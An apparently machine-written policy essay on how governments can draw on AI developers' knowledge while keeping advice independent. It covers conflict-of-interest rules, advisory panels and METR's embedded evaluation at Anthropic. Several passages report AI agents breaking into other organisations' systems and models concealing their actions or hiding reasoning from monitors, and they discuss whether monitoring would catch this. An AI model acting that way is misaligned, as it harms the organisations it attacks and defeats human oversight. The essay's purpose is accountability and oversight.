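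## Which rules keep advice independent without losing developers' knowledge?

To learn what developers know without letting them judge their own products, a government can take evidence from their staff and leave the conclusions to people with no current stake in the company. Asking advisers to declare their interests is usually the first remedy governments try, but it achieves much less.

### Disclosure can backfire

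Under disclosure, advisers state their ties and readers decide how far to discount the advice. This takes almost no effort and excludes nobody. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether readers discount enough. Students saw jars of coins briefly from a distance and guessed how much the coins were worth, with advice from other students who had a better look. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high.

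| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16 | $14 |
| High guesses, and the guesser didn't know | $20 | $17 |
| High guesses, and the guesser knew | $24 | $18 |

Advisers exaggerated more when the guessers knew about the advisers' conflict of interest. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than guessers who didn't know about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers exaggerated to make up for the expected discount, while others felt that exaggerating was acceptable once the guessers had been warned.

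Later tests gave mixed results. Ismayilov and Potters stated their result in their title, *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (2013). Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The burden of disclosure* (2013) that people trusted a conflicted adviser less but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure fell when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private.

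Experts may not discount work by people with conflicts of interest either. In a trial that the *BMJ* published in 2019, Leslie John and colleagues told randomly chosen reviewers at a medical journal about authors' conflicts of interest. Across 1,480 manuscripts, the information made no difference to the reviewers' ratings.

The best evidence for disclosure rules comes from people who can still avoid a conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict often avoided it so that they could report having none. Such a rule could discourage a professor from taking a developer's money, but it can't have the same effect on a developer's employee, who already has the conflict.

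The coin experiment is a weak reason to stop disclosing interests, because its advisers were students with no reputation to protect, while a developer's chief scientist expects to meet the minister again. But it is a good reason not to rely on ministers to correct for bias themselves. An official should give the minister a note of the adviser's interests before the meeting, and the minister should decide after the adviser has left. A specific note, such as "owns shares in the company worth about four years' salary", is much more useful than "works in the industry".

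### Recusal and bans

Recusal lets an adviser with a conflict of interest stay on a panel but leave the room for some items. It works well for narrow decisions, such as whether to fund the adviser's own laboratory, and the panel loses that person's knowledge only briefly. But an OpenAI employee on a panel about frontier AI would have to leave for almost every item, so recusal works badly when the conflict covers the panel's whole subject.

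A British case shows the difficulty. Matt Clifford, once the prime minister's AI adviser, chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on research, much of it involving AI. In 2026 Anthropic appointed him to a role, and he intended to remain ARIA's chair. Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the science committee, wrote to the AI minister about this in September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She described the Anthropic job as a "global lobbying role", called holding both posts "a clear conflict of interest", and asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve.

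Clifford could leave the room whenever ARIA discussed Anthropic, but many researchers who apply to ARIA could be an AI company's competitors, suppliers or recruits. He would also learn about unpublished research, and would still know it after recusing himself. Onwurah asked what protected such information, but she did not allege that he had misused any.

A simpler rule would ban the appointment of anyone who currently works for a developer, owns its shares or takes its money. The European Commission has filled a scientific panel under such a rule, so recruitment under a ban is possible. The main objection is that a ban excludes the people with the most recent knowledge. In 2007 the US Congress limited how many advisers with conflicts of interest the Food and Drug Administration could use, then dropped the limit in 2012 after complaints that the agency was struggling to fill its committees.

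In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine recommended a compromise for groups writing medical guidelines, in which the chair should have no conflicts of interest and members with conflicts should be a minority. This keeps some inside knowledge in the group. But on an AI panel, one well-informed employee of a developer among ten outsiders may have far more than an equal share of the influence, because the others can't check what the employee tells them.

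A ban should not cover people who have built a career on one view of AI, because almost every expert has a view. A government can instead appoint people whose views differ.

### Moving between companies and government

The evidence on whether hopes of a private-sector job bias officials is mixed. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers who left the US financial regulator for private law firms had generally been tougher, which can be a good way to show future employers their skill.

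Britain relies mainly on waiting periods and limits on lobbying. Rishi Sunak, who had set up AISI as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025 and said he would give the fees to charity. The appointments watchdog told him not to lobby the government for them until two years after he left office. That limits his use of old contacts, but it doesn't stop ministers or testers still in government from hoping for a job with an AI company.

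A government could require testers to take six months' paid leave before joining a company whose model they have tested. At AISI's top salary for staff below its senior leaders, this would cost £72,500 for each person who left. A more serious drawback is that some good people would never apply. A much longer wait would be worse, because knowledge of frontier models goes out of date within months. Someone who has left a developer and sold all their shares can assess other companies' models very well, but they should also wait before judging anything they helped to build.

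### Separating evidence from judgement

The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which classifies substances by whether they cause cancer, uses "invited specialists" who have important knowledge but also a conflict of interest. They can answer questions and join discussions, but they can't chair a meeting, write about the cancer data or take part in the final evaluation. The agency applies these limits to campaigners as well as companies. At its 2015 review of the weedkiller glyphosate, the invited specialist was a scientist who worked with an environmental group.

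The US National Transportation Safety Board does something similar when it investigates air crashes. It makes the manufacturer and the airline "parties" to the investigation, and their engineers help examine the wreckage. Lawyers and insurers can't take part. The companies may propose findings, but the board's own staff do the analysis and its members decide the probable cause. The board can also subpoena documents.

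The strongest objection to involving developers is that whoever explains the evidence can shape the conclusion. In *Safety in the Skies*, RAND researchers warned at the end of the 1990s that the US National Transportation Safety Board relied too heavily on parties that might face lawsuits over the same crash. They recommended that it use more independent experts and laboratories. The problem would be worse with AI, because investigators can take possession of an aircraft's wreckage, but a model's training records stay on the developer's computers.

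### Public money and legal powers

Assessors with no ties to developers need somebody else to pay them. Twenty people at AISI's £145,000 rate would cost £2.9 million a year, about 4% of its budget, although computing would add a lot. Public funding also pays for people to become experts, which none of the other rules does. But a government that wants AI to help the economy has interests of its own, so assessors need fixed terms and a budget that ministers can't cut in response to a result they dislike.

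Even well-paid outsiders can't assess records they never see. The EU has gone furthest in addressing this. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the maker of a general-purpose model, and its scientific panel can ask it to do so. The Commission can also demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint panel members to evaluate it. A company that refuses or supplies false information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

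The Act mostly applies to models that companies put on the market, so it may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of how they assess the risk of catastrophe from internal use, but the developers write these summaries themselves.

Developers can fairly object that government computers would become a target for spies, and that staff who fear a legal demand may write less down. A legal power also makes developers less willing to cooperate, and officials can't ask for information they don't know exists. AISI gets a lot from developers through goodwill, so a British law should keep voluntary testing and use the legal power only when a developer refuses.

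### How four existing systems compare

The EU's scientific panel has the strictest membership rules. Each expert must be independent of AI companies and publish a declaration of interests. The AI Office must manage any remaining conflicts.

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires advisory committees to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and normally to meet in public. A separate criminal law bars expert members from working on matters that affect their own finances. An official can waive this ban if the need for the member outweighs the conflict of interest. The White House used a similar waiver power in 2025 to cover David Sacks's financial interests in cryptocurrency and AI.

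American agencies can easily get round the rules by appointing someone as a "representative" of an industry instead of an independent expert, because the law on financial conflicts then doesn't apply. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2004 that some agencies gave this label to people they wanted for their individual expertise. The Act also covers committees but not individual conversations, so none of its safeguards apply when a president telephones the head of a developer.

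The climate panel, the IPCC, adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in 2011 after an outside review found that it had none. The policy covers the panel's leaders and main authors. It distinguishes a conflict of interest from a strong opinion, so a scientist who has long argued for a view but would gain nothing if it prevailed has no conflict. An author with a conflict that can't be resolved may still serve if their contribution is unique and the IPCC can manage the conflict, but the IPCC must disclose the exception publicly.

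The UN Panel's founding resolution is much less detailed. Members serve in a personal capacity, must disclose conflicts of interest, and can't be UN employees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the resolution leaves other procedures vague.

| System | Can a developer's employee serve? | Are declarations public? | What happens to a remaining conflict |
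|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | No | Yes | The AI Office must manage it |
| US advisory committees | Yes | Usually not | Recusal or a waiver |
| UN Panel | Yes | The resolution doesn't require it | Mitigation, including recusal |
| IPCC (for an energy company's employee) | Yes, if there is no unresolved conflict | No, but exceptions are | Resolve it, or explain the exception publicly |

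The European rule is the best of the four for advice on whether a model is dangerous, provided that the panel can also question people who don't qualify for membership. The American idea of balance suits broad questions about values but works less well for technical findings, because three biased views from different companies don't add up to an accurate test result.

### The UN Panel and its donors

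In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN Panel published a brief on the break-in on 21 September. The panel said in the brief's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), that developers had overlooked basic security and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions.

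Four days later, Ahmed's investigation for the British news site Byline Times, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (2026), reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Ahmed wrote that the UN then acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

At least one indirect tie was already public. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that its first backers included Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The UN's *Panel Members* page lists Bengio's position at LawZero, but a reader would have to look up the donors.

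The acknowledgement is less damaging than it sounds, since anyone who screens 40 prominent AI experts should expect to find conflicts of interest. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that the UN had assessed members' declarations before nominating them and agreed measures such as recusal where necessary.

The brief's harsh tone doesn't show whether money biased the advice. It gives little reason to think the panel was protecting OpenAI, but some of these donors fund research on catastrophic risk, so the likelier bias might be towards alarm, and an investor in Anthropic could even benefit from criticism of OpenAI. Ahmed's report of ties doesn't include the evidence needed to show that money altered the advice, which would have to come from the drafts or discussions, such as a passage that changed after a donor complained.

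Declaring interests privately is not enough. The UN panel's preliminary report named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tech Policy Press pointed out that the report gave no amounts, and wanted the panel to explain how it discloses and manages its members' interests. The UN could publish each member's declaration and say who stepped back from which section. With that information, readers could have judged the September brief for themselves.

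### Yoshua Bengio's roles in Britain

A dispute in Britain concerned Bengio's two roles, as chair of the *International AI Safety Report* and founder of Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In April 2025 the government gave notice that it planned to give Mila a £720,000 contract without competition. Kahl explains that the report needed writers who answered to Bengio as its chair, and that Mila could employ them.

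In July 2025 Bengio joined the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, AISI's £27 million research fund. By February 2026 the fund was supporting 60 projects, including one that Bengio leads at LawZero.

Kahl describes how ministers answered questions from members of the House of Lords about both arrangements. On the contract, a minister said the law required the government only to confirm that it had assessed conflicts of interest, and that it had done so. The minister did not say whether the government would publish a summary.

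Ministers gave a fuller answer about the grant, in response to a question in October 2026. They said LawZero will receive up to £697,756 over 21 months for staff and overheads, and that the money goes to the organisation, not to Bengio. They also said the advisory board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". Ministers had also been asked which interests the board's members declared and when members had to step back, but they did not answer that part.

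The board is separate from the grants, and this safeguard answers the most serious suspicion, that Bengio helped to choose his own project. The size of the grant doesn't suggest favouritism either. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average would be £450,000, and a grant of up to £700,000 is not unusual for a project that has to employ people for almost two years.

A narrower concern remains. The board's advisers help guide the research, and someone who shapes a programme's priorities can favour their own kind of work without seeing an application. The government announced the board on the day it opened the first call for proposals, so Bengio could have influenced that call only if officials had consulted him beforehand. Nobody has shown that they did, and Kahl describes these concerns as questions for the institution, "not allegations against the scientist".

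The case shows that several officials can each check one decision properly while nobody considers the decisions together. AISI could fix this with little work by having one official keep a public page on each senior adviser, listing their other roles, any public money their organisations receive, and what they have agreed to stay out of. Had such a page existed, the government would have had an answer ready for the Lords.

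### What METR could check at Anthropic

Outside evaluators can examine some of what developers keep private. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering the period up to 15 July. In it, the company raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, then reviewed that part of the report.

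For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

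The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A minister who had read only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic cut nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions, although they made small changes after its comments. This is reassuring about one review, but a veto makes published reviews less informative as a group, because readers can't tell how many unfavorable ones a company has blocked.

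Anthropic gave up the veto in October, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic can still remove confidential information from what the evaluators publish, but METR can say that material was removed and whether it mattered.

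METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In a companion review of the August report's section on automated research, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

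The deeper access still produced useful information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was probably true, but "about two" would have been more informative.

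Even preparing for outside scrutiny can reveal mistakes. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission. While collecting transcripts for METR, it came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

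In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has few staff, and it acknowledges that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It takes no payment for its assessments, but developers provide its access and computing credit. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

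Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, but the answer is too harsh, because METR has published criticism that Anthropic presumably did not welcome. METR can give a government useful evidence, but it cannot replace a body that can demand the records.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that an evaluator's approval means little unless other scientists can see the evidence, because there are no agreed methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. An accountant, by contrast, can certify a company's books because there are agreed rules for keeping them. Companies won't publish all their evidence, but a government can get part of the benefit of publication by letting two or three separate teams see the full records and publish their disagreements.

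### Hearing developers as witnesses

Suppose testers suspect that a new model hides its reasoning from the people monitoring it. Only the developer's engineers know how they trained it. A minister could get their knowledge, and an independent judgement of it, in the following way.

1. The minister asks an assessment team a specific question: how often does the model hide its reasoning, and would the developer's monitoring catch it?
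2. An official checks the team's interests and publishes them. Nobody on it may have a salary, shares, a grant or a job offer from any frontier developer.
3. The team decides which records it needs. A senior executive of the developer signs a statement that the company has supplied all of them, with a legal penalty if this is knowingly false.
4. The engineers who built and monitored the model answer the team's questions on the record, without the company's lobbyists. Any employee can also speak to the team in private.
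5. Engineers from a rival developer comment on the methods. They have a conflict too, but it points the other way. They don't see the first company's secrets.
6. The developer gets five days to point out factual errors and confidential details in the draft. The team records every change the company asks for and whether it agreed.
7. The team writes its conclusions alone, including any dissent. The developer can attach a one-page reply, and the minister receives both.

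The team needs to search the records itself as well as take a random sample, because a random sample is likely to miss very rare events. If one transcript in a thousand showed the model hiding its reasoning, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But if the three incidents that Anthropic first found had each appeared in only one of the 141,000 transcripts, a sample of the same size would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of them.

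The team also has to keep companies' secrets, or the companies will have a good reason to resist. According to its 2026 account of its confidentiality rules, METR already limits information about unreleased models to the researchers who need it, and they refer to the models by codename. Government assessors would need similar rules and security clearance.

The whole process could fit into the 30 days that the American testing scheme allows before a release, if the government had chosen and cleared the team beforehand. In an emergency, the team could give the minister a first answer within a day, based on the engineers' testimony and whatever records it had, and mark the claims it had not yet checked.

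Britain could now write most of these steps into AISI's agreements with developers, but it would need a new law to impose the penalty in step 3 and to compel a company that refused. Until Parliament passes one, the team should list every record that a developer withheld and tell the minister which of its conclusions could change if it saw those records.
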